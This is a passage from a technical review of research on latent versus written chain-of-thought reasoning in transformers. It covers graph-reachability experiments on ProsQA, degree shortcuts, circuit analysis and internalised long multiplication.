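3. Attention also gives the other edges a little weight. The feed-forward network removes these small amounts and makes the remaining nodes equally strong.

After three thoughts, the set is {A, B, C, D, E, F}. The answer stage compares the two candidates with the vector for this set and gets 1/√6, or about 0.41, for D and zero for I. Unlike the search frontiers described earlier, these sets keep the nodes from previous hops, so extra thoughts do no harm in the construction once the set stops growing.

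The number of thoughts, D, can be large. On a single chain of 1,000 nodes, D is 999, whereas a search that doubled its reach at each iteration would need only ten iterations. Continuous thought could match that in principle, since Xu and Sato's theorem covers it as well as looping. But doubling requires the model to track what lies ahead of every node, not just of A, so its vectors would have to store much more information.

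Zhu and colleagues also trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four hops. Coconut answered nearly all of them correctly. Chain of thought and direct answering both scored about 75 percent, against 50 percent for guessing, and a twelve-layer chain-of-thought model reached 83 percent. They report that the trained Coconut model's internals resemble the construction, although researchers have since questioned whether trained models hold superpositions.

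The written solutions in ProsQA contain only the correct path, without the dead ends that a search would explore, so this experiment doesn't compare D continuous thoughts with an n²-step written search. To write "A is B" instead of "A is E", a model has to work out within its layers which branch leads to the answer. A model that wrote out the whole search might have done much better.

### How long a written search must be

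Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that written reasoning about reachability needs at least on the order of |E| log |V| tokens in the worst case, for a graph with |E| edges and |V| nodes. The question is about that long, because it names each node with log |V| binary digits, so the chain of thought has to grow at least in proportion to the question. A written breadth-first search, which explores all nodes one hop away, then all nodes two hops away and so on, stays within a constant factor of this bound.

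The proof turns parity into a graph problem. Each position in a string of bits gets an "even" node and an "odd" node. A 0 bit connects even to even and odd to odd, while a 1 bit connects even to odd and odd to even. A path from the first even node then reaches the last even node only if the number of ones is even. Amiri and colleagues show that when a chain of thought is much shorter than its input, setting a small fraction of the input bits can be enough to determine every token in the chain, and so the answer. But setting only some of the bits can't determine parity, because flipping any remaining bit changes the answer.

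The bound assumes that each attention head attends to exactly one position, but it doesn't rest on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. Under the same assumption about attention, computing parity with a written tally takes one token per bit, while the number of pause tokens needed grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

The bound also doesn't prove that continuous thought needs fewer steps than written reasoning. In the parity graphs, the path runs through half the edges, so Zhu and colleagues' construction also needs one thought per bit. A clear separation between the two would require graphs with short paths but many branches. Zhu and colleagues left open whether written search provably needs more steps than their construction.

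Amiri and colleagues tested the written search with four-layer transformers on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. On graphs with more than five nodes, models that wrote out a breadth-first search were nearly perfect, while models that answered directly were at chance. On five-node graphs, both kinds scored about 90 percent. The researchers suggest that there were too few different five-node graphs to teach a model how to write the search. The experiment shows that models can learn to write out searches of this length, but it doesn't test whether they extrapolate to graphs larger than those in training.

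Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reached a similar bound from a different starting point. In their model, each time a transformer produces a token, only a fixed amount of information can pass from the text before any given point to the text after it. They proved that reachability on a graph with n vertices and m edges then needs a number of written tokens at least proportional to m. Their written search takes O(n²) tokens, which matches the bound only for graphs with many edges. The two theories give different answers for parity, which needs no written steps in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, so their agreement about reachability is reassuring.

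Tomlinson and colleagues showed that a model can follow a given number of edges by writing one token per hop if every node has exactly one outgoing edge, however many other nodes there are. On this task, chain of thought needs no more steps than a continuous-thought model that makes one hop per thought. Hop count alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model has to write.

Tomlinson and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 reachability problems with 5 to 101 nodes. Its accuracy fell to chance as the graphs grew when reasoning was turned off, but stayed nearly perfect when reasoning was on. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the number of nodes. In a separate test with visible reasoning, limits of 50 and 100 words led to more errors on larger graphs, but 200 words were still enough at 101 nodes. Those graphs could have around 300 edges, so the model probably didn't need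 to write down every edge. A worst-case bound therefore doesn't determine how long the reasoning has to be on typical graphs.

### Why suitable weights may not be learned weights

These constructions show that a model with the right weights exists, but most don't show that one model works at every size. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input size, and a latent model built for an eight-input expression has no slots for a ninth. Their theorems could be true even if every trained model failed just beyond its training range.

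Other results put tighter limits on how the model may vary with input size. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that looped transformers with blank tokens keep essentially the same power when one simple procedure must generate the model for every input size. Zhu and colleagues go further and use the same weights for all graphs up to a maximum number of nodes and input length. Every node must have its own token, and the vectors need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens.

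Training continuous thoughts is a separate problem. If the learning signal comes from the final answer, it has to pass back through every thought, so the computation gets deeper as thoughts are added. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) identifies this depth as an obstacle, and its method trains on gradually harder problems. Zhu and colleagues left open how training leads to this kind of search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies the training dynamics of continuous thought on the same reachability task.

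In the theorems, the number of steps can also grow with the problem, but experiments often fix it. Cheng and Zhang's model uses six thoughts, which are too few for twelve hops if each thought covers one hop, but more than enough if each thought doubles the reach of the search. Each thought also passes through four layers, which together might cover several hops. A model that succeeds at twelve hops with six thoughts must cover more than one hop per thought or use a shortcut.

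## What happens on deeper graph searches when only the regime differs?

In theory, six thoughts can be enough to search twelve hops, but a trained model may not learn such a search. When Cheng and Zhang gave their five models problems deeper than those they had trained on, the two latent versions did best and the version that wrote out its steps did worst.

The experiment gives good evidence that feeding hidden states back into a model of this kind helps it extrapolate. Its evidence against written reasoning is much weaker, because the model that reasons in writing learned from proofs that leave out the search, and the shortcut that Cheng and Zhang blame for its failure should have helped it on the deeper graphs.

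### Five models, one backbone

The problems come from an extended version of ProsQA. Hao and colleagues built each original graph one node at a time. They gave each new node about 1.5 parents on average and chose deep nodes as parents more often, which makes the solutions longer. Nodes without parents get people's names and the rest get invented nouns, so a typical question is "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The graphs average 23 nodes, 36 edges and a shortest path of 3.8 hops. There are 17,886 training problems.

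For ProsQA-Ext, an extended version of ProsQA, Cheng and Zhang generated 400,000 training problems of three to six hops. They kept the mix of graph sizes, path lengths and numbers of shortest paths close to ProsQA's, but assigned the labels at random and shuffled the premises and candidates. To test the models within the trained range, they reused ProsQA's graphs with new labels. They used a different generator for the test problems of seven to twelve hops.

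All five models have four layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 256 numbers, and start from random weights. One answers directly, one writes the shortest proof first, and one gets six pause tokens. Cheng and Zhang train the other two, which use continuous thoughts, on answers alone. They do not include looped transformers.

In the "full-latent" model, the first thought comes from the end of the question, as in Coconut, so six thoughts take only five feedback steps. The model can attend to the premises throughout, including when it answers, so in principle it could work out the answer from them without using its thoughts.

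The "bottleneck" model can't do that. It also has access to the premises while it produces the thoughts, but its answer stage receives only the six thoughts as input. In the example graph, those six vectors would have to contain everything needed to write "A is D", including both names.

The best-controlled comparison is between the pause-token and full-latent models. They have the same training problems, answer-only training, number of extra positions and access to the premises. They differ only in whether each extra position receives a blank or the previous position's output. The written model differs from the others in a second way, because its training also rewards reproducing a particular proof.

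### Which models extrapolated

Cheng and Zhang plot the accuracies without giving the numbers, but they describe the order in words. The last column of the table summarises the shortcut tests described below.

| Model | 3–6 hops | 7–12 hops | Degree cue that strongly affected its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Weakest, and varies between seeds | Well below the latent models | Edges into the candidates |
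| Written proof | High, but falls as hops increase | Lowest | Edges into and out of the root's successors |
| Pause tokens | Just below the latent models | Well below the latent models | Edges into the candidates |
| Full-latent | Nearly perfect | Second highest | Neither |
| Bottleneck | Nearly perfect | Slightly above full-latent | Neither |

Surprisingly, the latent models learned the task from answers alone. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without its gradual replacement of written steps, it scored 76.1 percent on ProsQA, no better than the 76.7 percent of a model that answered directly. Cheng and Zhang used about 22 times as many problems and trained a small network from scratch, whereas Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. Either change might explain the different results.

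### Degree shortcuts

A node's in-degree is the number of edges that enter it, and its out-degree is the number that leave it. Hao and colleagues designed their generator to balance the two candidates' families of nodes, so that models couldn't exploit a difference between them. But Cheng and Zhang found that the right candidate still tends to have a lower in-degree than the wrong one. A model could also get a hint from the root's immediate successors, because the one that leads to the answer tends to have a lower in-degree and a higher out-degree than the others.

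To find out which models used these cues, Cheng and Zhang built matched pairs of problems that differ in one cue but have the same right answer. To vary the candidates' in-degree, they redirected one or two edges that were not on the solution path, to the right candidate in one version and to the wrong candidate in the other. A model that searches from the root should give the same answer to both. The direct and pause-token models were much less accurate when the right candidate had the higher in-degree. The effect was much smaller in the latent models and smallest in the written one.

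The written model used the other cue. In the second set of pairs, the root has two successors, and Cheng and Zhang changed which of them had the lower in-degree minus out-degree. The written model tended to begin its proof with that successor, and its final answers changed accordingly. The other four models were hardly affected.

These tests show that the non-latent models relied on degree cues. The latent models may also have used shortcuts, since the tests cover only two cues and the latent models still responded slightly to one of them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) argues that Coconut's thoughts tend to pick up superficial correlations from the training data.

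Such cues are easy to create by accident. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found one in PrOntoQA, the dataset that ProsQA was modelled on. Repeatedly moving to the child node with the most children of its own solves every problem in PrOntoQA. A model could do this largely by counting how often each name appears in the question.

### Do the thoughts follow the search?

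Cheng and Zhang then used representational similarity analysis to test whether the models' hidden states track the search frontier as it moves away from the root. They compared many problems in pairs, measuring how much the frontiers differed at a given depth and how much the model's hidden states differed at a given thought. If a thought represents the frontier, problems with similar frontiers should produce similar thoughts, so the two sets of differences should be correlated.

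If the model searches outwards, later thoughts should match deeper frontiers. Cheng and Zhang score this with a measure they call diagonality:

diagonality = (S_forward − S_fixed) / (S_free − S_fixed)

Each S is the match between thoughts and frontiers, summed over all depths. S_fixed uses the same thought for every depth, while S_free uses the best-matching thought for each depth. S_forward can use a different thought for each depth, but it can't match a deeper frontier to an earlier thought than it uses for a shallower one. A score of 1 means the best matches move steadily forwards, and 0 means that allowing this movement doesn't improve the total match. The score depends on the order of the matches, not their strength.

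The bottleneck model had the highest and most consistent alignment scores, followed by the full-latent model. The written model showed some alignment, as expected from its training on step-by-step proofs, while the direct and pause-token models showed almost none.

Alignment alone is weak evidence, because models can show such patterns without using them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of GPT-2 with Coconut's gradual method but replaced the fed-back thoughts with learned blanks. This model showed the same frontier-like pattern as Coconut. Removing Coconut's thoughts at test time lowered its accuracy on ProsQA only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent.

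Other researchers found much the same in pretrained models. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four latent methods on ProsQA, and three kept almost all their accuracy with no latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, after reasoning in text, or after latent thoughts. On ProsQA, the models' accuracy when answering directly was within 0.4 percentage points of their accuracy with latent thoughts. The benefit of latent training on these problems therefore seems to come from the training itself, which also shows the model written proofs, rather than from the latent thoughts at test time.

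Models trained from scratch behave differently from fine-tuned ones. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found that a fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0 percent on ProsQA with or without its thoughts. On a simplified version of the task, a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent when they removed the thoughts. Cheng and Zhang also trained from scratch, and their bottleneck model can answer only from its thoughts. But the model might work out the answer while processing the premises and store it in the first thought, and the other five might only copy it.

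### Swapping edges and transplanting thoughts

The next experiment tests that possibility. Suppose the example graph has two chains of equal length, A to B to C to D and G to H to J to I. The question is whether A is a D or an I, and the answer is D. Swapping the destinations of the two edges at depth two, so that B leads to J and H leads to C, changes the answer to I but leaves every node with the same number of edges.

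Suppose a model advances one hop per thought. After one hop it has reached B in both graphs, so its thoughts should be alike. After two hops it has reached C in the original graph and J in the swapped one. If we copy the "J" thought into the run on the original graph, the model should next use the original premise "J is I" and reach the wrong candidate. Copying the earlier "B" thought should change nothing.

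Cheng and Zhang ran this test at every depth and every thought. They replaced one thought with its counterpart from the swapped graph, kept the original premises and let the model recompute the later thoughts. In the bottleneck model, replacing an early thought could change the answer when the swap was near the root, but deeper swaps changed it only when a later thought was replaced. If the first thought had contained the finished answer, replacing it should have changed the answer for swaps at every depth. This is the study's best evidence that the model builds up its answer over successive thoughts.

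They also measured the distance between the two runs' thoughts, minus the distance between their first thoughts. This measurement can't show how much the model had already worked out before the first feedback step, so the transplants are more informative.

The pattern was less clear in the full-latent model and absent in the pause-token model. Cheng and Zhang conclude that only the bottleneck model strongly adopts a recurrent search, and the causal evidence for a search algorithm mostly concerns that model. Yet the full-latent model extrapolated almost as well. Perhaps it runs a similar search that is harder to detect because the answer stage can still use the premises, or perhaps extrapolating on these graphs doesn't require this kind of search.

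### More than one hop per thought

Because the bottleneck model has only six thoughts for up to twelve hops, Cheng and Zhang describe its search as a "soft" loop, in which a thought can cover several hops. They reasoned that such a model should tolerate small changes in the number of thoughts, and in their test it kept its accuracy with five, six and seven. The full-latent model lost accuracy with five thoughts, and the pause-token model lost accuracy with seven blanks.

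This fits a soft loop, but it would also fit a model that usually finishes a thought or two early. Adding or removing one thought is too small a change to show whether extra thoughts would extend the search beyond twelve hops. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026), later thoughts on ProsQA tended to favour deeper nodes, with a rank correlation of 0.833. But once the right answer had ranked highest, further thoughts spoiled answers about as often as they corrected them, at rates of 15.6 and 16.1 percent.

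A model may also not need to make all twelve hops during its thoughts. It can combine neighbouring premises while it processes the question, so one lookup covers a longer stretch of the path. Four layers are enough to do some of this combining before the first thought.

### A circuit of eight components

Cheng and Zhang also looked for the parts of the bottleneck model that carry out the search. The model has 16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks. To test whether one of these components mattered, they replaced its output during all five feedback steps with its average. They removed components this way, one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit chose the same candidate as the full model at least 90 percent of the time and explained at least 80 percent of the variation in how strongly the full model preferred one candidate.

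Eight components remained. On the problems used for pruning, this circuit agreed with the full model 91.9 percent of the time. On new problems of seven to twelve hops, the results were as follows:

| Components active during the feedback steps | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| The selected eight | 90.9% |
| Eight chosen at random | 55.8% |
| All except the selected eight | 52.7% |

With two candidates, chance agreement is about 50 percent, so these eight components contain most of what the feedback steps need. The figures measure agreement with the full model, not accuracy. The components that process the premises and produce the answer were also left intact, so the whole task uses more than these eight.

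The circuit responded to transplanted thoughts much as the full model did. On eight-hop problems with edges swapped at depth four, the most effective transplant raised the share of answers that matched the swapped graph by 63.9 percentage points in the circuit and 69.9 points in the full model. These results give a rough idea of the missing accuracies. A rise of 69.9 points is possible only if the full model chose the wrong candidate on at most about 30 percent of these problems before the transplant. In a later analysis, the circuit solved both problems in only 43 of 96 pairs. If errors within a pair were independent, its accuracy would be about 67 percent. The best model in the study may therefore search far from perfectly, at least after pruning.

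One attention head in the last layer does most of the lookup. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position and copies the values from the positions that match. When Cheng and Zhang edited a premise such as "A is B", changing the left side affected the answer mainly through the keys, while changing the right side affected it mainly through the values. The head therefore finds a premise by its source, A, and retrieves its destination, B, much as the second layer does in the construction by Zhu and colleagues. The last feed-forward network then helps determine what the next thought retains and looks up.

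Part of the answer comes from the candidates' end of the graph. The two candidates appear in the question, after all the premises, so their hidden states can already contain information about which chain each belongs to. Cheng and Zhang replaced the thoughts' queries with queries from a run that started at the other chain's root, and the model's preference for the right candidate weakened. It also weakened when they replaced the candidates' keys with keys from a graph whose endpoints had been swapped. When they made both changes together, the preference returned.

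The model therefore compares the state of its search with information it worked out earlier about the candidates. The thoughts of a model trained by Zhu and colleagues also departed from pure breadth-first search, which would treat every node on the frontier alike. In three training runs, the model's fourth thought matched nodes on the best path with a score of 9.0 to 9.6, but frontier nodes in general with a score of only about 2.2.

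The error ranges for the circuit results cover variation between graphs, not between training runs. Since repeated training can produce different algorithms, another bottleneck model might learn a different circuit.

### What else changes on the larger graphs

The larger graphs all have the same number of nodes and premises, so any differences between seven hops and twelve can't be due to longer questions. Each half of a graph consists of a path of H hops to one candidate, plus 13 − H other nodes.

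The generator's design also explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. Cheng and Zhang write that no superficial feature of their graphs reveals the answer, but later report that the models exploited degree cues. The first claim is true of the larger test graphs but not of the training graphs. In the test graphs, both halves follow the same rules and only the choice of root determines which candidate is right, so a strategy that ignores the root can score only 50 percent on average. The candidates' in-degrees are also equal, so the cue used by the direct and pause-token models can't distinguish between them, which helps to explain why those models did poorly.

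This makes the latent models' success more convincing, because to beat 50 percent they had to connect the root with the right candidate somehow. But the shape of the graphs also changes between training and testing. All the extra edges lead to nodes off the two main paths, so every node on those paths except the two roots has exactly one parent, and tracing backwards from a candidate never involves a choice. In the original ProsQA graphs, nodes can have several parents, and there are 1.6 shortest paths on average.

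Cheng and Zhang found no clear pattern of backward search in any model. But they looked for a search that proceeds step by step across the thoughts, so they could have missed backward work done while the model processes the question. This is a real possibility, given the evidence that candidates' hidden states contain information about their chains. "Forward search" may therefore describe only part of what the bottleneck model does.

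The change of generator also means we can't attribute the whole drop between six and seven hops to depth. Testing the models on graphs of three to six hops from the new generator would separate the effects of graph shape and depth.

A better training set would remove the degree cues. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* trains on graphs made of a random 20-node tree and an exact copy of it. The right answer is one of the deepest nodes in the original, and the wrong answer is the matching node in the copy, so the two have identical surroundings. The paper's training and test problems cover similar depths, so it doesn't measure extrapolation. But training all five of Cheng and Zhang's models on such graphs would show whether the non-latent ones fail because of their regime or because the training data let them learn an easier rule.

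### Why the written model came last

Cheng and Zhang attribute the written model's failure to its shortcut at the root. That doesn't fit the graphs they tested it on. The successor on the right path always has one incoming edge and at least one outgoing edge. The wrong successors are all off the path, where the extra edges lead. The average in-degree of an off-path node is

(38 − 2H) / (26 − 2H)

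which is 2 at seven hops and 7 at twelve. The written model prefers successors with few incoming and many outgoing edges, so its shortcut should usually point the right way, and should become more reliable as the path gets longer.

The search also gets easier on longer paths, because they leave fewer wrong branches. At twelve hops, a model that writes out its proof only has to avoid one off-path node and otherwise copy the next premise at each step. If choosing the first step were the main problem, this model should do better at twelve hops than at seven.

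The length of the proof is a more likely cause. The model never wrote more than six premises in training, and at twelve hops it has to write twelve, some at output positions it has never used. It may stop too early, lose its place or write an edge that isn't in the graph. Scoring each written premise separately would show which of these happens.

The training proofs, like ProsQA's, also leave out the search, so the model has to choose the right branch before it writes anything. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in models that wrote a path from the root of a tree to a leaf. Early in training, they predicted the nodes near the target leaf far more accurately than those near the root, although the gap narrowed later. Hao and colleagues found that the original ProsQA model that wrote out its reasoning often made up edges after following a dead end.

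The study's result therefore applies to written reasoning that records only the solution, and not to a written breadth-first search.

### Deeper ProsQA problems in pretrained models

No direct replication or published reply had appeared by early December 2026. The nearest independent test is in *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), which fine-tunes three pretrained models on ProsQA and tests them on problems with seven and eight hops. It includes two latent methods, Coconut and CODI, each with six thoughts. CODI trains latent reasoning to match the hidden states the same model has after written reasoning. Two other test sets, "DAG" and "Dense", change the structure of the graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

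| Pretrained model | Regime | ProsQA test set | 7 hops | 8 hops | DAG | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Written | 71.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 36.4 | 22.0 |
| | Coconut | 98.0 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 58.7 | 65.7 |
| | CODI | 82.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 95.1 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 89.0 | 36.1 |
| | Coconut | 98.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| | CODI | 97.5 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 60.5 | 63.7 |
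| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Written | 96.6 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 94.5 | 47.4 |
| | Coconut | 98.5 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| | CODI | 96.5 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 63.1 |

The written models again came last on deeper problems, even though two of them had scored over 95 percent on the ordinary test set. They scored only 10 to 12 percent, where guessing between the two candidates would give 50. To score that far below chance, a model must either favour the wrong candidate or, more plausibly, often name something that isn't a candidate. A proof that stopped too early could produce such an answer, since it would end at a node partway along the path.

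The latent models may therefore lead largely because they still name one of the two candidates. Coconut's 53.4 percent at seven hops with Llama is barely better than guessing. Correcting for guesses with 2A − 1, where A is accuracy, gives about 7 percent, compared with 47 percent for Coconut with GPT-2. Zeng and Zhang also sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, which gives a long proof more chances to go wrong.

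On the DAG problems, the order reversed for the two larger models. Written reasoning scored 89.0 and 94.5 percent, while Coconut and CODI scored between 59 and 65 percent. Written reasoning therefore handled one change in graph structure far better than latent reasoning did, so the collapse in its accuracy at seven hops looks more like trouble with longer proofs than a general failure to learn the task.

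## What happens on longer multiplications and operation chains?

In the graph experiments, the written proofs left out the search, so a model had to find the right branch before it wrote anything. Long multiplication and chains of arithmetic operations have no branches to choose between, so the written working can include every step. This makes these tasks a fairer test of explicit chain of thought.

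A two-layer model can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly without writing out intermediate steps, and researchers have partly worked out how. But nobody seems to have published the crucial test, which is whether it can multiply five-digit numbers. The evidence on operation chains is better. Models that learned to write two operations per step can solve chains far longer than those in training, but only if the number of operations is even.

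### Why multiplication is hard to do in one go

In the earlier example of 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 add up to 408. A model that answers directly has to produce 408 one digit at a time, so what matters is how much information each digit depends on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, number the digits from the right. In 12 × 34, a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, while b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. The total for column k is

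ĉ(k) = the sum of a(i) × b(j) over all pairs with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column.

| Column | Digit pairs | Carry in | Column total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

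Each digit of a product depends on the pairs of digits, one from each number, that are multiplied in its own column and, through carries, on the pairs in every column to its right. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten pairs when two four-digit numbers are multiplied, and the fifth depends on fifteen when the numbers have five digits. In an ordinary line of text, the digits in these pairs are far apart. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this difficulty comes from the layout and disappears on a two-dimensional grid.

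When Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer to answer four-digit multiplication problems directly, it got about 81 percent of individual digits right but less than 1 percent of whole answers. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one first, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between, and neither did a twelve-layer model.

### Internalised multiplication at fixed lengths

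Researchers first got around this problem by showing models worked steps during training and then removing them. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher model wrote out its steps, and a student model learned to reproduce information from the teacher's hidden states without writing the steps itself. GPT-2 Medium reached 96 percent on five-digit multiplication this way, compared with 2 percent when it learned from answers alone. GPT-2 Small reached 97 percent on four-digit problems but only 10 percent on five-digit ones.

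Deng and colleagues' later method deletes the written working a few tokens at a time. It needs no teacher model and handled much longer problems. The table gives its results for GPT-2 Small, in percent.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Internalised steps | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each number length in the second row had its own training set of 808,000 problems of only that length, so the row doesn't test whether a model trained on four digits can extrapolate to nine. The 99 percent at nine digits shows that GPT-2 Small can fit nine-digit multiplication into its twelve layers.

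On eleven-digit multiplication, the model couldn't internalise all the steps, though it still scored over 70 percent with some of them removed. Training was also unstable. In one comparison on nine-digit multiplication with an aggressive deletion schedule, two runs differed only in their random seed, but one solved the task and the other failed once the written steps were gone.

### Where the model keeps its partial products

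Bai and colleagues used the same method to train a much smaller network from scratch on 80,800 four-digit problems. The network had two layers with four attention heads each, and it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. It was the smallest network in which internalisation worked, which made it practical to examine its internal computations.

In the example 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the model processes each number from its rightmost digit, so the input begins with 1338 followed by 5105. It produces the answer in the same order, so its third digit is the 9 in the hundreds column. Computing this digit requires 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 18, plus a carry of 1 from the tens column, where the total is 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16.

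The work takes two stages:

1. In the first layer, an attention head picks out two digits, one from each number, and leaves a record of that pair in the hidden state at its current position. This begins while the model is still taking in the second number, before it has produced any of the answer.
2. In the second layer, when the model is about to produce an answer digit, the heads attend to the few positions that hold the pairs it needs.

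For the hundreds digit, the main storage places are these:

| Position in the text | Pairs stored there | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First digit of the second number | a₂ and b₀ | 3 × 5 |
| Third digit of the second number | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 3 × 1; 1 × 0 |
| First digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 3 × 5; 1 × 1 |

This can be drawn as a tree, with the answer digit at the root, the storage positions at the next level, and the digits of the two numbers at the leaves. The other answer digits have similar trees.

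The attention heads probably don't multiply the digits. When a head divides its attention between two digits, it outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, which is enough to identify the pair. A later component, presumably a feed-forward network, then has to turn "3 and 5" into 15.

The storage also fits an earlier guess by Deng and colleagues. They found that deleting the intermediate steps from the front worked far better than deleting them from the end, and suspected that deleting from the front lets the model spread the deleted steps over all the input positions.

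To support their account, Bai and colleagues averaged the attention patterns over 1,000 unseen problems. They also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the internalised model, the input digits affected the answer digits they should, while the directly trained model lacked some of these dependencies. A linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of hidden-state values, recovered the column totals much more accurately from the internalised model than from the directly trained one. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering, and a few details are still unclear, such as where the model gets a₀ × b₀ when it computes the hundreds digit.

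Their next experiment shows that written steps aren't essential even in training. They trained the two-layer network on answers alone but added a second objective, predicting each column total from the output of two attention heads. It reached 99 percent accuracy. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once, which suggests that the two models worked somewhat differently despite having almost the same accuracy.

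### Could the same tree handle five digits?

Some of what the four-digit model learned should be reusable on longer numbers. It represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Neither this arrangement nor the fact that 3 × 5 is 15 depends on how long the numbers are.

Longer numbers change which digits the model has to find and where they are. A five-digit problem has 25 digit pairs instead of 16, and all nine new pairs involve a digit place that was absent from training. The extra digit in the first number shifts the second number one place to the right, along with the storage positions. The largest possible column total also rises, from 350 with four-digit numbers to 440 with five-digit ones.

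A general version of the tree would follow a rule such as "for column k, collect every pair whose places add up to k". A narrower version would be a fixed list of the positions to look at for each of the eight answer digits. The two make exactly the same choices on four-digit problems, so we can't distinguish them using attention patterns from those problems and would need to test a longer one.

Bai and colleagues trained and tested on four-digit numbers only, and apparently no one has since tested an internalised model on unseen digit lengths. The fixed list looks more likely, because training on one length doesn't require the model to learn anything more general. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to count using examples of a single length, the models didn't extrapolate to other lengths.

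For the same reason, a failure at five digits would reveal little about internalisation. A better experiment would be to train a model on numbers of one to nine digits, gradually remove its working, and then test it on twelve-digit problems against a model that kept its working.

### What researchers have tested on longer numbers

No published experiment appears to compare explicit and latent reasoning directly on multiplications longer than those in training. Some studies compare the two at lengths seen in training, and others test longer numbers with only one kind of reasoning.

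Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) make the closest comparison at familiar lengths in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiplications of up to five digits by five. When the model answered directly, it struggled at 3 × 3 and failed completely on larger problems, but when it wrote out its working, it was almost perfect. They then replaced each written digit-by-digit result with a single latent token, a vector that encodes the whole number. Accuracy hardly changed, and at 5 × 5 it was slightly higher.

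That result is only weak evidence about other forms of latent reasoning, because the training specified exactly which number each latent token should hold. The model was following the written method in a different notation. Coconut's training, by contrast, doesn't specify what a thought should contain.

Zhu, Wang and Sui also tested whether the model used the intermediate results it wrote, by changing a number in the working and letting the model continue. When they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model wrote 59471, the result the altered carry should give, instead of 59451. But when multiplying a number by 1, the model often copied the number and ignored the altered carry. A model can therefore write out long multiplication in full and still use a shortcut for the easy parts.

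Written working helps on longer numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained small transformers on numbers of up to ten digits. Their models first multiply one number by each digit of the other, then add these products one at a time. For 37 × 925, they write 185, 74 and 333, followed by the running sums 185, 925 and 34225. With position codes that mark matching digits, the models' median score over four runs was at least 78.55 percent on multiplications of up to 20 digits by 15. With either of two more standard treatments of position, the same working helped only up to about 12 digits by 12. Models without the working mostly failed even at the trained lengths.

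Cho and colleagues explain why writing out the working helps. A model that adds a long list of numbers in one go has to look at one digit from every number. If it writes down each running sum, it needs only one digit from the latest sum and one from the next number, so the amount of information needed for each token stays the same however long the problem gets. The internalised model's tree lacks this property because the middle columns contain more pairs as the numbers get longer.

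In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), models write steps that imitate a Turing machine. They were trained to multiply a 50-digit number by a one-digit or three-digit number, and they generalized to 100-digit numbers multiplied by numbers of the same short lengths. Each column therefore adds at most three digit products, so this version of the task avoids much of what makes multiplication hard.

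*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested latent reasoning in looped models on several tasks, including multiplication. The models worked without written steps, and the number of loops increased with the length of the problem. They did better on longer problems than models that answered directly, used pause tokens or ran a fixed number of loops. The paper did not compare them with a model that writes out its working, and its results can't be compared with those of Cho and colleagues because its models used no positional encoding.

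### Operation chains with steps merged or left out

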